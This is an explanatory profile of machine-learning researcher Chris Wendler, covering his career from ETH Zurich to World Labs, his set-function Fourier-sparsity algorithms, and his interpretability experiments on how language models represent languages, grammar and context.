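# Chris Wendler: from set functions at ETH Zurich to interpretability and world models

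## Who Chris Wendler is and what his career consists of

Chris Wendler is a machine-learning researcher who studies what happens inside neural networks and now trains world models, which predict or generate how an environment looks and changes, often in response to actions. By April 2026, his homepage listed him as a research scientist at World Labs, as does the CV of his former supervisor Bau. World Labs calls its field "spatial intelligence", and its *About Us* page describes models that perceive, generate and interact with virtual and physical worlds. The company announced in September 2026 that it was joining the chipmaker AMD, according to the post list in its *Research & Insights*.

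Before joining World Labs, Wendler earned a doctorate at ETH Zurich and held postdoctoral posts at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and at Northeastern University in Boston. His doctorate was mathematical work on set functions, which assign a number to every subset of a finite collection of items. His postdoctoral work was mostly experiments on language models, image generators and protein-folding models. The bibliography site CSAuthors, in its entry *Chris Wendler*, lists at least 27 papers between 2019 and 2025.

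### The four posts and their dates

Wendler's homepage puts the posts in order but dates none of them. Papers and other dated pages give the following brackets.

| Post | Earliest dated evidence | Latest dated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate, ETH Zurich, with Markus Püschel | September 2019 (address on a paper) | 2023 (thesis) |
| Postdoc, EPFL, with Robert West | February 2024 (address on a paper) | December 2024 (a paper with West, posted before the move to Northeastern) |
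| Postdoc, Northeastern, with David Bau | 9 February or 2 September 2025 (his page for students) | February 2026 (address on a paper) |
| Research scientist, World Labs | April 2026 (his homepage) | Mid-2026 (Bau's CV) |

At ETH Zurich, Wendler belonged to the Advanced Computing Laboratory. His most regular co-author was Markus Püschel, whose CGO 2026 conference profile lists his interests as signal processing, program generation (software that writes software), software performance and hardware design. Wendler's work drew on signal processing, the mathematics of filtering and analysing data such as sound. Püschel had worked on an algebraic theory of signal processing, which Wendler extended to set functions and to data on other ordered structures. Wendler also wrote with Bastian Seifert, Panagiotis Misiakos, Andisheh Amrollahi, Andreas Krause and Dan Alistarh of IST Austria. The 2019 date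 comes from *Powerset Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wendler, Alistarh and Püschel, 2019), which gives Wendler an ETH address, but he may well have started earlier. The thesis year, 2023, is firmer because CSAuthors and Wendler's own reference list agree on it.

At EPFL, Wendler worked in Robert West's Data Science & AI Lab. According to EPFL's *Robert West*, the lab combines AI and language processing with computational social science, which uses large data sets to study how people behave, and emphasizes AI that is safe for humanity. Wendler's first dated paper from the lab is also his best-known early work on language models. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) gives Wendler, Veniamin Veselovsky, Giovanni Monea and West equal credit and lists all four at EPFL. Clément Dumas, then a master's student, did a research internship in the lab under Wendler and West, as he recalls in *About me*,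 and Wendler advised Julian Minder's master's thesis. Wendler also worked with Viacheslav Surkov and Caglar Gulcehre on image generators, and with Saibo Geng on forcing language models to follow a grammar. It is unclear when his EPFL post ended. His joint papers with West are a poor guide because they kept coming out in 2025. Bau's CV lists one from that year's NeurIPS conference, with Wendler, West and Bau among the authors.

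David Bau's group at Northeastern mainly studies the internals of trained language and vision networks. Bau also directs the National Deep Inference Fabric, a $9 million project with US government funding that lets outside researchers inspect very large models remotely, without owning the hardware. Before he arrived, Wendler had links to the group through Jannik Brinkmann and Aaron Mueller, who had both published with Bau before writing a paper on grammar in language models with Wendler in January 2025. Wendler's collaborators at Northeastern included Bau, Brinkmann, Mueller, Can Rager, the doctoral students Kevin Lu and Rohit Gandikota, and the master's student Kerem Şahin. Bau's CV lists at least five works co-written with Wendler, and his Khoury College of Computer Sciences profile shows one of them among his recent publications.

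Wendler started this post sometime between late January and 2 September 2025. *Deciphering Deep Learning*, the research plan he wrote for joining the lab, appears to date from January 2025, since it describes the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as happening that month and cites a document he accessed on the 24th. In *Prospective students and collaborators* (Wendler, 2025), he was already asking people to write to his Northeastern address. That page is dated "09/02/2025", which could mean 9 February (European order) or 2 September (American order). He calls the research plan "recent" there, which suggests February, but the page's topics differ from the plan's, with world models added and one protein-folding model replaced by another, which would fit September better.

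Wendler left Northeastern in early 2026, or perhaps somewhat before. *Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), first posted in February, lists him at Northeastern, but authors commonly keep the affiliation under which they did the work. Some online profiles also still list him there, but his homepage is more recent, and Bau's CV confirms that he has left by listing him under former postdocs. The CV was up to date in mid-2026, since it includes papers accepted for conferences later that year and a new postdoc due to join in October.

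The evidence for Wendler's career is fairly good, and most of it does not depend on his word. Papers confirm the three academic addresses, and Bau confirms both the Northeastern post and the World Labs title. The claim that he trains world models at World Labs comes only from his homepage.

### Layers, activations and mechanistic interpretability

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets them, usually by stochastic gradient descent, which runs the network on small batches of examples and slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. The calculation runs in successive steps called layers, and the numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed and only the activations change from input to input.

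Llama-2, the family of language models in the 2024 EPFL paper, makes this concrete. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer then adds a correction to that list:

new list = old list + f(old lists of this token and of all the tokens before it)

Here f is the layer's calculation, which depends on its parameters. The smallest Llama-2 has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers, so it produces about 131,000 activations per token, counting only layer outputs. The largest has 80 layers and lists of 8,192, so it produces about 655,000. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table of numbers to get a score for each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

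The list keeps the same length from the first layer to the last, which matters for nearly everything Wendler did with language models. Because the length is constant, a researcher can treat a list from the middle of the model as if it were the final one, or copy it from one run into another, and the calculation can still run.

The design does not show how the model gets its answers, because the model learned the procedure in training and it is spread over billions of parameters. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal computations produce a network's behaviour. In his research plan, Wendler describes the field as reverse engineering and asks how training by gradient descent comes to implement algorithms at all.

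Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, find four uses of the word "mechanistic". In the strictest technical sense, a mechanistic claim is a claim that a particular part of the network causes a particular behaviour. A looser technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The other two uses refer to communities of researchers more than to methods. Some of Wendler's work meets the strict definition and some meets only the loose one, so the label alone is a poor guide to how strong a given result is. The field also hasn't agreed on what a finished explanation would look like. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as still largely qualitative, dependent more on human judgement of experiments than on compact mathematical laws, and notes that its practitioners share no formal definition of a mechanistic description.

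### Three kinds of evidence

Wendler's results also differ in what could prove them wrong, so it helps to sort them by kind of evidence as well as by employer.

Much of the ETH work consists of theorems and algorithms. A correct theorem holds whenever its assumptions are met, but real data may not meet them. Several of Wendler's algorithms, for example, need a set function to be Fourier-sparse, meaning it has few non-zero coefficients in a chosen Fourier basis. He and his co-authors applied the idea to auctions in which people bid on bundles of goods. A proof cannot show that real bidders value bundles this way, so this has to be checked against data.

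At EPFL and Northeastern he mostly studied trained models, either by reading their activations without changing them or by intervening in the models. In one test of the first kind, Wendler and colleagues prompted Llama-2 to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese, and decoded the middle layers as though they were the last. The English "flower" ranked above the Chinese word. This result fits two explanations. The model may translate into English on the way, or its middle layers may hold concepts in a form that belongs to no language but lies closer to English than to Chinese. Wendler and colleagues favour the second explanation, after further analysing the geometry of the activations.

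In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations and observe the effect on the output. In the protein paper from Northeastern, Lu and colleagues did this with ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, three models that predict a protein's three-dimensional shape. They ran one protein containing a hairpin, a strand that doubles back on itself, and one containing a helix through a model. They then copied the activations for the hairpin region into the helix region of the other protein and checked whether the output now had a hairpin there. They also did the reverse. They performed this procedure, called activation patching, about 10,000 times.

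When the team replaced the activations throughout the 48 blocks (groups of layers) at the core of the model, the transplanted hairpin appeared in about 40% of cases. For those cases, they then copied the activations one block at a time. The models keep two sets of activations, one for each amino acid in the chain and one for each pair of amino acids. Copying the amino acid activations worked only in roughly the first eight blocks, while copying the pair activations began to work around block 25. This suggested that information about the chain moves into the pair activations early on. When the team tested this by cutting the pathway between the two sets in the early blocks, hairpins almost stopped forming.

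This is much stronger evidence than a reading. The transplant shows that certain activations are enough to change the shape, and the cut shows that the effect needs a particular route. But the result applies only to some proteins, because even the full transplant failed to produce the new shape in about six cases out of ten, and the block-by-block figures leave those cases out.

Neither approach shows how a mechanism arose. To study that, researchers can train a model under changed conditions, such as with some pattern missing from the data, and compare it with one trained in the ordinary way. Wendler turned to such questions in his plan for Northeastern. One idea was to train small models on the board game Othello, with the same games written in several notations that would act as artificial languages, and see whether the models came to represent the board in one shared form. Small models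 take little compute to train, so a researcher can repeat the training many times with different settings. But an Othello model may not learn the way a large language model does.

Wendler therefore paired the small models with real ones. Some developers publish copies of a language model saved at intervals during training, and he proposed to run his measurements on those copies in sequence. This can show when an ability appears in a model of realistic size, but not whether it would have appeared with different data, because the training happened only once and nobody altered it.

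## Theory and algorithms: learning set functions at ETH Zurich

A set function assigns a value to every subset of n items, so it has 2^n values, or 1,048,576 for 20 items. Such functions describe what a bidder would pay for each bundle of goods, how much each group of sensors reveals about a building's temperature, or what each coalition of players can win in a game. Usually nobody has all the values, and a researcher can only query the function one subset at a time. Each query may require running a simulation or asking a bidder a question. According to Püschel and Wendler's *Discrete Signal Processing with Set Functions* (2020), auction designers typically allow at most 500 questions per bidder.

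A few hundred values can determine a set function only if the function has some structure, because otherwise the remaining values could be anything. Much of Wendler's work at ETH, which led to his 2023 thesis *Machine learning on non-Euclidean domains: Powersets, lattices, posets*, relies on Fourier-sparsity. (A powerset is the collection of all subsets of a set.) A Fourier transform turns the 2^n values into 2^n coefficients, so it helps only if the function is Fourier-sparse, meaning that nearly all the coefficients are zero. Whether a function is Fourier-sparse depends on the transform. The sparse autoencoders in his later work use a different notion of sparsity.

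### From a shift to a Fourier transform

The ordinary Fourier transform writes a sound as a sum of waves. Waves are convenient because delaying a complex-valued wave only multiplies it by a number. Püschel's algebraic signal processing uses this property to construct other Fourier transforms. It starts with the choice of a shift, the counterpart of a delay, and different shifts give different transforms. Filters are then sums of scaled shifts, and the Fourier basis consists of functions that every shift only multiplies by a number.

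Sets have no single obvious shift. Püschel and Wendler work through five choices, which they call models 1 to 5, and each has a separate shift for every item. Two of them are enough to follow most of what comes later:

- In model 5, the shift by item x toggles x: the new value at A is the old value at A with x added if it was absent, or removed if it was present. This gives the Walsh–Hadamard transform, the classical choice for set functions.
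- In model 4, the shift by x adds x: the new value at A is the old value at A ∪ {x}. Toggling twice restores the original function, but nothing undoes this shift, because it discards the values of all sets without x.

Write N for the full collection, s(A) for the value of subset A and ŝ(B) for the coefficient that belongs to subset B. The model 4 transform and its inverse are:

ŝ(B) = sum of (−1)^|A∩B| · s(A) over all A with A ∪ B = N

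s(A) = sum of ŝ(B) over all B that share no item with A

The Walsh–Hadamard versions use every subset each time:

ŝ(B) = sum of (−1)^|A∩B| · s(A) over all A

s(A) = (1/2^n) · sum of (−1)^|A∩B| · ŝ(B) over all B

Take two items, a and b, each worth 1 alone and worth 1.5 together, with the empty set worth 0.

| Coefficient | Model 4 | Walsh–Hadamard |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1.5 | 0 + 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.5 |
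| {a} | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 − 1 + 1 − 1.5 = −1.5 |
| {b} | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 + 1 − 1 − 1.5 = −1.5 |
| {a, b} | 0 − 1 − 1 + 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 − 1 − 1 + 1.5 = −0.5 |

Adding the coefficients of the sets that do not contain a recovers its value in model 4: 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Recovering the same value in Walsh–Hadamard takes all four coefficients: (3.5 + 1.5 − 1.5 + 0.5)/4 = 1.

The model 4 coefficients can also be interpreted in terms of a customer's needs. Suppose each item covers some of these needs, and a bundle is worth the total weight of the needs it covers. Here only a covers needs worth 0.5, only b covers another 0.5, and both cover a further 0.5. The coefficient of the empty set is the value of the full bundle, and each other coefficient is minus the weight of one of these three groups of needs. A positive shared weight makes the items substitutes, worth less together than the sum of their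 separate values. If the pair were worth 2.5, the shared weight would be −0.5 and the items would be complements. Püschel and Wendler prove that every set function can be represented this way if weights may be negative.

With two items, neither transform yields any zeros, but with more items, one can yield far fewer non-zero coefficients than the other. Which one does depends on the function, so choosing a basis amounts to making an assumption about the data. If 20 items all cover the same single need, every non-empty bundle is worth 1. Model 4 then has two non-zero coefficients, while all 1,048,576 Walsh–Hadamard coefficients are non-zero. A function that equals 1 on sets of even size and −1 on sets of odd size has only one non-zero Walsh–Hadamard coefficient, but all its model 4 coefficients are non-zero.

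Püschel and Wendler tested that assumption on 46 temperature sensors at a research laboratory in Berkeley. They kept only the 1,082 coefficients for sets of at most two sensors and used them to approximate how informative each group of sensors was. The relative error was about 0.5% in model 4. They had to estimate the Walsh–Hadamard coefficients for the same sets from up to 100,000 sampled values, and the error with those coefficients was about 29%.

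A drawback of Model 4 is that its basis functions are not orthogonal, so one cannot measure each coefficient independently of the others. The standard guarantees for recovering a sparse function from noisy data don't apply to this model.

### The sparse-learning algorithm

If a learner already knows which k coefficients are non-zero, k queries are enough to compute their values. For each of these coefficients, indexed by a set B, the learner queries the set of all items outside B. This gives k linear equations, which Püschel and Wendler prove always have exactly one solution. The hard part is finding out which coefficients are non-zero. Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues gave an algorithm for this in *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (2020), which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2021.

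The algorithm brings in the items one at a time. It relies on a simple relation between the coefficients before and after a new item x arrives. Each old coefficient, say for the set B, splits into two new ones, for B and for B ∪ {x}, and these add up to the old one. If the old coefficient is zero, the algorithm takes both new ones to be zero as well. The steps are:

1. Start with a single item and compute its two coefficients from the values of the empty set and of that item.
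2. Bring in the next item x. For each set B whose coefficient is not zero, put B and B ∪ {x} on a list of candidates.
3. For each candidate, query the set of items introduced so far that lie outside it. Half of these values are already known from the previous round.
4. Solve the linear equations for the candidates' coefficients, discard the zeros, and return to step 2 until every item is in.

In the paper's example, a tablet is worth 2, a laptop 2 and a tablet pen 1. The tablet and laptop are substitutes, worth 2 together, while the tablet and pen are complements, worth 4. The laptop and pen are worth 3, and all three items are worth 4. Starting with the pen gives coefficients of 1 for the empty set and −1 for the pen. Adding the laptop splits the 1 into 3 and −2, and the −1 into −1 and 0. The 0 is the coefficient for the set of laptop and pen, which don't affect each other's value. The algorithm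 drops that set and, with it, the set of all three items. Adding the tablet therefore leaves six candidate coefficients instead of eight, and five of them are non-zero. By then the algorithm has queried seven of the eight subsets, and the coefficients give the value of the eighth, the tablet alone.

Saving one query is not much, but the saving grows quickly with the number of items. Each round needs one new query for every coefficient that survived the previous round, and at most k can survive. In the early rounds there are fewer than k subsets to begin with. Adding this up gives the paper's bound:

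number of queries ≤ nk − k log₂ k + k

For n = 20 and k = 16, the first four items require at most 16 queries in total, and each of the other 16 items requires at most 16. The total is at most 272 queries, compared with 1,048,576 subsets. Computation grows as nk².

The bound holds if the function is exactly sparse and its non-zero coefficients never cancel. In practice, the algorithm treats any coefficient smaller than 0.001 as zero. Cancellation matters because each coefficient at an early stage is a sum of several final ones, and the algorithm discards all of them if the sum is zero. Wendler and colleagues prove that the set of functions where this happens has measure zero, so a function with coefficients drawn independently from continuous distributions avoids it with probability one.

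This is less reassuring than it sounds, because real problems are not random draws. The basic algorithm starts from the value of the empty set. If a bidder would pay nothing for no items, that value is zero and the algorithm would discard everything at once, so the example starts from the pen. The algorithm can also fail on graph cuts, which count the connections between a group of nodes and the rest of a network, when all connections have equal weight.

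Wendler and colleagues therefore added a variant of the basic algorithm, SSFT, called SSFT+. It replaces s(A) with s(A) plus a randomly weighted sum of the values of s on the sets made by adding one item to A. In model 4, this multiplies each coefficient by a known random number, which the algorithm divides out at the end. The random numbers prevent most cancellations, but the algorithm can still fail. SSFT+ needs roughly n times as many queries, since each value of the new function can require up to n + 1 values of s.

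### How it did against rivals

SSFT had its largest advantage in choosing where to place sensors in a water network to detect contamination. With 50 possible locations, it recovered the function with no measured error from about 10,000 queries in 2 seconds. A Walsh–Hadamard method needed 16.7 million queries and 47 minutes to reach a relative error of about 0.0001. With 500 locations, SSFT still had no measured error, but it took 7.2 million queries and almost five hours. The experiment confirms that the advantage is large in practice, but SSFT was almost certain to have one because the form of these functions suits it. The score of a group of sensors is a sum, over contamination events, of the best score that any sensor in the group achieves, and Wendler and colleagues prove that functions of this form are sparse in model 4.

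The sensor-placement tests are deliberately less favourable to SSFT, since sparsity isn't guaranteed there. On the 46 Berkeley sensors, SSFT found placements as good as those of a method based on compressive sensing, a technique for recovering sparse signals from few measurements. SSFT was much faster but needed more queries, which would be a disadvantage where queries are the limiting factor. On 357 traffic sensors under a Californian highway, the compressive-sensing method did not finish in time. Another Walsh–Hadamard method matched SSFT's placements but needed orders of magnitude more queries and time.

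In the auction test, the team simulated bidders for 98 goods and compared both versions with a Walsh–Hadamard method that Amrollahi and others published in 2019. The table gives the average relative error and number of queries per bidder.

| Bidder type | SSFT | SSFT+ | Walsh–Hadamard rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 57%; 3,000 | 0; 229,000 | 0; 781,000 |
| Regional | 1.2%; 20,000 | 0; 646,000 | 0; 781,000 |
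| National | 1.2%; 71,000 | 1.5%; 3,305,000 | 27%; 781,000 |

SSFT performs much worse than the rival method on local bidders and slightly worse on regional ones. SSFT+ matches the rival's accuracy on both with fewer queries and only about half as many coefficients, which supports the idea that model 4 suits valuations of this kind. For national bidders, no method recovers the function exactly, and SSFT+ uses four times as many queries as the rival without improving on SSFT. Even the smallest query count in the table, 3,000, is six times what a real bidder would typically answer.

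Püschel and Wendler had stayed within 500 queries in an earlier simulation with 20 goods. For each type of bidder, they computed all the coefficients for 25 bidders, picked the 500 most important positions, and then made only the queries those positions required for 25 new bidders. This gave more accurate valuations than fitting polynomials of degree two. But an auctioneer would first need complete valuations from similar bidders, which are hard to get.

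Püschel and Wendler then worked with Jakob Weissteiner, Sven Seuken and Ben Lubin to build these ideas into a complete auction procedure, described in *Fourier Analysis-based Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2020). In an iterative auction, bidders answer questions over several rounds, so earlier answers can guide later questions. Püschel and Wendler report that the procedure achieved state-of-the-art results in several auction settings.

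### Neural networks for set functions

The sparse-learning algorithm fills in one partly known set function. *Powerset Convolutional Neural Networks*, presented at NeurIPS 2019, is about sorting many fully known set functions into classes. Convolutional networks for images apply the same small filter at every position. Wendler and colleagues adapted this to sets by replacing movements across an image with shifts for sets. In the simplest filter, the output at a set A is a weighted sum of the value at A and the values at the sets formed by removing one item from A, with a separate weight for each item. Another version adds items instead. Pooling layers, which shrink the data between filters, merge two items into one, halving the number of subsets.

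The team tried seven tasks, all with ten items and hence 1,024 values per function. Three used synthetic data: distinguishing functions built from different sets of Fourier coefficients, counting the items a function depends on, and recognising submodular functions, in which an item adds less value the larger the set it joins. The other four used real hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two members, such as a paper's co-authors. In two of these, the network had to decide whether ten members formed a complete link or part of a larger one, and in the other two it had to identify which hypergraph a sample came from. The baselines were an ordinary neural network and several graph networks. The figures are the percentage accuracy of the best variant of each kind.

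| Task | Powerset network | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier patterns | 88.5 | 65.5 |
| Number of relevant items | 97.5 | 95.8 |
| Submodularity | 88.6 | 89.8 |
| Links, co-authorship | 84.8 | 84.7 |
| Links, bills in Congress | 68.7 | 67.2 |
| Origin, four hypergraphs | 94.8 | 96.0 |
| Origin, six hypergraphs | 73.5 | 73.7 |

Powerset networks outperform graph networks by a large margin only on the Fourier patterns, which the team generated with the transform that belongs to one of the powerset network's own shifts. On the real data, the two kinds of network perform about equally. Wendler and colleagues suggest this is because a powerset network gives each item its own weight, so it treats two hypergraphs with the same structure differently if their members come in a different order. Graph networks, they suggest, handle reordering better because they use the same weight in every direction.

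They call the experiments prototypical. The network has to store every value of the set function, so the approach stops being feasible at about 30 items, which have roughly a billion subsets. They also point out that deep learning succeeds partly because it has plenty of data, which these tasks lack.

### Lattices, causal graphs and a solver competition

The shifts for sets use only union, intersection and difference, and the first two have counterparts in many other ordered structures. In a lattice, any two elements have a smallest element above both, their join, and a largest element below both, their meet. For subsets, these are the union and the intersection, and for the divisors of 12, ordered by divisibility, they are the least common multiple and the greatest common divisor. Püschel, Seifert and Wendler extended the framework to data on lattices in *Discrete Signal Processing on Meet/Join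 Lattices* (2020). In *Causal Fourier Analysis on Directed Acyclic Graphs and Posets* (2022), they extended it to partially ordered sets, or posets, where joins and meets need not exist.

A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, is a network of arrows without loops, often used to represent causes and effects. It defines a partial order, since some nodes lie upstream of others. *Learning DAGs from data with few root causes* (NeurIPS 2023), by Panagiotis Misiakos, Wendler and Püschel, is about finding the arrows from data, on the assumption that the data come from a small number of root causes. In his research plan, Wendler groups this paper with the learning techniques and applications that came out of Fourier-sparsity.

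Wendler also worked on a project at ETH that had little to do with Fourier analysis. For a machine-learning competition at NeurIPS 2021, he and five others from ETH tuned SCIP, an open-source program for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. The team came third of 15 overall and first among students, as Valentin, Amrollahi and colleagues (2022) report in *Instance-wise algorithm configuration with graph neural networks*. Wendler's research plan mentions the student ranking, while its reference list gives the overall one.

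SCIP had more than 2,500 settings. The team narrowed these down to 353 combinations, and for the two larger benchmarks to the 60 or 40 most useful ones. They ran the solver for 15 minutes at a time to record how each combination performed, then trained a graph neural network to predict the best one for a new problem. Compared with the default settings, the total score improved by 12% on one of the larger benchmarks and 35% on the other. The score measures how quickly the solver closes the gap between its best solution and the best bound it has proved.

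A third benchmark had only 117 varied problems for training and validation, so Valentin and colleagues sorted them into six groups and chose one combination of settings for each group. The total score improved by 8%, but only because of large gains on a minority of runs. The chosen settings beat the default in 38 of 100 runs, and runs were 37% worse on average.

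## Measurements and interventions inside trained models at EPFL

At EPFL, Wendler began studying trained models. He could not assume their structure, as he could with the functions he had studied earlier, so he had to find it. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, he, Veselovsky, Monea and West tested whether Llama-2 converts other languages into English internally. The model dates from 2023 and is now several generations old. About 90% of its training text was English and only 0.13% was Chinese, though that was still 2.6 billion of two trillion tokens.

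### Reading the middle layers

The team used the logit lens, a method that a blogger called nostalgebraist published in 2020. It takes the list of activations after some earlier layer j and scores the tokens from that:

scores = U × (list after layer j)

U is a fixed table, with one row per token, that the model normally applies only after its last layer. The lens needs no training, unlike a variant called the tuned lens, which learns to map middle-layer lists onto the model's final prediction. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it would learn to predict the final Chinese word, hiding any earlier English stage.

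They also needed words that clearly belong to one language, so they picked 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. They added 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. The model had to translate a word, repeat it, or use it to fill a gap in a sentence.

The "fleur" prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" and an opening quotation mark for the model to continue from. In the largest Llama-2, prompts that ask for a translation into Chinese go through three phases:

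| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Favoured word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. Fifteen bits would mean that all 32,000 tokens are equally likely, and one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. In the first half of the layers, neither the English nor the Chinese word has noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rises sharply and falls again, while the Chinese word's climbs slowly and overtakes it near the end. The probability of the word in the input language stays at zero throughout.

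Token energy measures how much of a list is relevant to the choice of the next token. It compares the list's direction with the rows of U, on a scale where a typical token's own row scores 100%. The score is only about 20% while English dominates. This is the main reason Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers hold concepts rather than literally translating into English. They think these concepts are close to English because of the training text.

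The low token energy shows that the lists contain much besides the next word, but the model could still store an English word in the small part that the lens can read.

The English phase was also less regular when the model only had to repeat a word. In that task, Chinese rose together with English or ahead of it. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the English phase shrinks when a language has its own single-token words. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones. Their Estonian results don't fit this explanation, because Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers in the repetition task, although only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token.

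### Moving concepts between prompts

The logit lens shows which word a list resembles, but the model may not use that resemblance. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which applies the lens to models that reason in Japanese, calls such evidence suggestive rather than causal. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues looked for causes with activation patching, the copying method Wendler later used on protein models.

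They gave the smallest Llama-2 two prompts. One asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the other for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They then copied the activations at the last token of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time. Across 200 pairs of prompts of this kind, the favoured answer depended on the layer they copied:

- Layers 0–11: "lemon" in Chinese, as if nothing had changed.
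- Layers 12–16: "lemon" in Italian.
- Layers 17–31: "book" in Italian.

The middle result is the most informative, because neither prompt asked for "lemon" in Italian. By about layer 12, the model had determined the output language but not yet the concept, so the researchers could change one without the other. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues note that another team found the reverse when models recalled facts.

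This still left two possibilities. The model might represent the concept separately from the language, or it might keep a German "book", a Dutch "book" and so on, with a separate route for each pair of languages. To decide between them, the team averaged activations. If concept and language are separate, the activations at a word are roughly a sum:

activations for "Buch" = part for BOOK + part for German

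If the model represents the concept BOOK separately from language, averaging over several languages should preserve the concept and blend only the language parts, whereas if the two are entangled, the average should blur both. Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations at the word for "book" from five prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages. They then substituted this average for the activations at "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt, from a chosen layer onwards. When they started no later than layer 15, the model gave the Chinese for "book" with high probability, higher than when they copied from a single prompt. Averaging five prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this gain. Mixing languages also helped in Llama-2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

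In another test, the model had to define the averaged concept instead of translating it. A program that compares meanings scored these definitions about as close to dictionary definitions as the ones the model gave when prompted with the word itself, or slightly closer.

These experiments resolve the objection about cause, because changing the activations changed the answer. They are also good evidence against a separate route for each pair of languages. But the shared code could still be English. If the model turned all five words into the English "book", averaging them would work just as well. One of the five input words was already in Chinese, the language of the answer, which may have contributed to the gain, though the team repeated the experiment with other languages. Dumas and colleagues tested only simple words that are easy to picture, not words tied to one language, such as the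 German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

Dumas and Wendler share first authorship, and the paper states that Wendler did the work while at EPFL.

### Grammar shared across languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, asked whether models also share grammar across languages. Wendler is the second of four authors. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a list of activations x as a sum with few terms:

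x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + ...

Here b is a constant list, each v is a learned direction called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is active. For any input, nearly all the f's are zero. Features are meant to be easier to interpret than single activations, which often respond to several unrelated things. Unlike the basis in Wendler's ETH work, which the mathematics fixed in advance, an SAE's features are learned from data, so researchers have to check what each one stands for.

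The team trained SAEs on middle-layer activations from Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. They also trained simple classifiers on the same activations to detect grammatical properties such as gender, number and tense, with one classifier for each property and language. They then estimated which 32 SAE features influenced each classifier most.

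Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. When the team removed every feature that at least two languages shared, the Llama classifiers' average performance fell to 61%, which the paper describes as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so a fairly small set accounts for most of the drop. The overlap was similar in both models, which suggests that a model can learn shared grammar without training on a balanced mix of languages.

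The classifiers are an addition to the model, so a feature they rely on may not affect the model's own output. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also changed single features while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed one property without changing others, for example turning present tense into past but keeping gender and number the same. It failed for some properties, and it often required pushing a feature well beyond its normal range, which sometimes produced nonsense. The SAEs also learned their features from mostly English text, so they may have missed features specific to other languages and made the overlap look larger.

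### Do models work in English?

Later papers cite Wendler's results for different conclusions. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) cites the Llama-2 study as evidence for a concept space that lies closer to English, while *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) cites it as evidence for a language-neutral one. The two readings are compatible, since a model can use one representation for all languages that is still closer to English.

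Some newer evidence supports the lean towards English. According to *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Schut and others found in 2025 that models make key decisions in a space closest to English, whatever the input and output languages. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) combines the logit lens with patching and concludes that models first default to English and other widely used languages in Latin script. In translation from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. But some of that English may have come from the source text.

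Other results fit a language-neutral space better. *Under the Shadow of Babel* also cites an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found mostly language-neutral processing in the middle layers and English features dominating the early and final ones. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) decoded the middle layers of a model as it processed 948 audio clips. Both the clips and the prompts were in English, but the top word was English in 52.6% of readings and Chinese in 38.5%. That much Chinese would be hard to explain if the model simply worked in English.

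The most direct challenge, *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026), concerns the lens itself. It compares several ways of estimating a model's internal language, excluding cases where English is the source or target. In the later layers, the plain logit lens gives more weight to English, while the tuned lens and a statistical model of the activations favour the languages of the task. The paper concedes that the tuned lens may pull its readings towards the final answer, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. That bias may not explain the statistical model's results, though, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

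The shared representation is therefore better established than the lean towards English. Patching and feature removal both support the shared representation, whereas much of the evidence for the lean comes from a lens that may exaggerate it.

### A switch between context and memory

When a model is given the text "Paris is in England" and asked where Paris is, it can answer from the text or from its own knowledge. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for the place inside a model that determines which one it uses. They gave the model a false statement, a question, and an instruction to follow or ignore the statement. They counted an example as correct only if the model answered correctly under both instructions.

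They trained the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1 8B on 2,048 examples, then patched its activations. Copying the outputs of its attention components (the parts that bring in information from earlier tokens) in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from one source to the other. The answer from the text became likely only after layer 24. This suggests that the model first registers which source to use and fetches the answer later.

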